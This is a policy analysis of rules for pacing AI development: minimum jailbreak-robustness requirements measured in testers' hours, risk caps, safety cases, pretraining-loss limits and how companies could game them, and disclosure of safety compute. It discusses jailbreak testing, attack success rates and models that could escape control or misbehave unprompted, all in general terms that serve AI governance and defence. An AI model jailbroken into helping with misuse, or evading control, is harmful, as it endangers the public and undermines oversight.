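Governments could instead require a minimum level of robustness. For example, a developer might have to show that experts need an average of at least 100 hours to find a universal jailbreak for bioweapons requests, or that an automated attack needs a certain amount of compute to succeed on half of a set of harmful requests. The developer could meet the target with adversarial training, data filtering, classifiers or any combination of them, and would have a reason to look for the option that used the least compute.

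Testing whether a model meets such a requirement takes longer than the target time. Suppose jailbreaks turn up at random, on average once per 100 hours of work. A 40-hour test would then find none 67% of the time, so passing it is weak evidence of robustness. To be 95% confident that the average is at least 100 hours, testers have to work for about 300 hours without finding a jailbreak. At $200 an hour, that costs $60,000, which is trivial for a leading developer but noticeable for a small company.

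The UK AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, so a rule that allowed no universal jailbreaks would ban all of those systems. A rule based on the hours or compute needed to break a model can distinguish a model that takes ten minutes from one that takes seven hours. It would need regular updates because attack tools improve, and a model that took 100 hours to break in January might take ten in June. Testers would also have to adapt their attacks to each defence and keep some attacks secret, or developers would train against the test.

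An attack requirement would raise robustness more directly than any other rule considered here, but only for the subjects it covers. The model that took about five hours to jailbreak on biological misuse, but only ten minutes on other harmful requests, could have met a requirement that covered only biology.

Some proposals apply the same idea to every kind of danger at once. Lifland and colleagues think the ideal rule, if governments have time to prepare it, is a maximum level of risk assessed by outside experts. Their example is a limit of less than 1% existential risk per month, which would allow about 11% over a year. Companies could choose less efficient but safer methods, or move faster when they had good evidence of safety. But the assessments would be subjective, so an incompetent or malicious government could misuse the rule.

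Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, opposes relying on safety cases, in which a company has to convince outside auditors that a model won't cause harm or escape control. Nobody knows how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so the decisions would rest on judgement, and companies would press for approval. Blocking a release also doesn't prevent dangers that arise earlier, such as the theft of research results. Jailbreak resistance is easier to judge than most parts of a safety case, because testers can count the hours and attempts a jailbreak takes. But passing such a test can't show that a model is safe overall, because the model may still misbehave unprompted.

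### Limits on capability or loss

Another possibility is to limit how capable models become until safety work catches up. For example, Lifland and colleagues suggest that companies use only models at least nine months old to automate AI research. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss. Developers would agree not to cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

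Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. OpenAI reports it as log-perplexity, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each correct token. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.7 means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about a half. Pachocki expects major new capabilities to appear at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be.

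*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss on a fixed set of its own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. At the new rate, progress that used to take a year takes about seven weeks. A limit that seemed years away at the start of 2026 could therefore be close by the end of that year.

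Companies' losses per token aren't directly comparable if they split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. If two models have the same total loss of 140 on a passage, but one splits it into 140 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.7. Dividing total loss by the number of characters instead would remove the difference. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could easily create a shared dataset for the comparison.

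Larsen and colleagues worry more about deliberate manipulation of a loss limit. A model trained never to use the letter Z would have an infinite loss on any text that contains one, yet could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but a company could make subtler changes to its training data or to how it splits text into tokens. Researchers could also keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force and use them all once it ended, unless the rule restricted that research too. Larsen and colleagues still support a loss limit as one part of a wider set of rules.

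Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing its own loss curve. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit, one of which is that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. By the rule of thumb that five points double the length of task a model can complete, o3 could complete tasks about 21 times as long.

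Lorica reports Anthropic's reply that a loss limit would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems. This could also reduce robustness, since the later training stages of Tulu 3 made the model easier to jailbreak.

Limits on capability would give developers more time to work on robustness but wouldn't require them to spend it that way. Limits could also make the restricted models easier to attack if the models available to attackers kept improving. If a limit held a target at 80% on a knowledge test while an attacking model improved from 62% to 80%, the attack success rate would rise from 9% to 31% by Panfilov and colleagues' formula. A limit would improve robustness more reliably if developers had to reach a set level of jailbreak resistance, as well as a monitoring milestone, before exceeding the limit.

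### Disclosure without a minimum

Governments could also require companies to publish their compute allocation but let them choose the shares. Anthropic already voluntarily publishes its allocation as one of three measures of AI development, including the estimate of about 6% for safety. If auditors confirm such figures, a company can prove that it is slowing down, and Dean and Larsen hope this would start a "race to the top". The systems for collecting the figures would also be ready if a government later set a minimum.

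Disclosure alone would put little pressure on companies to spend compute on robustness. Dean and Larsen's categories count jailbreak searches with all other non-capability R&D, and safeguard classifiers are the only robustness work with a separate category. A company could stop searching for jailbreaks without changing any of the rounded percentages it discloses.

Developers could report defence compute separately with little extra work, since their job logs already contain the information. They could list the chip-hours used to search for attacks, train on them and run classifiers, along with the expert hours or attack compute that outside testers needed to break the finished model. Customers and regulators could then see whether a developer that used twice as much defence compute had a model that was harder to jailbreak.
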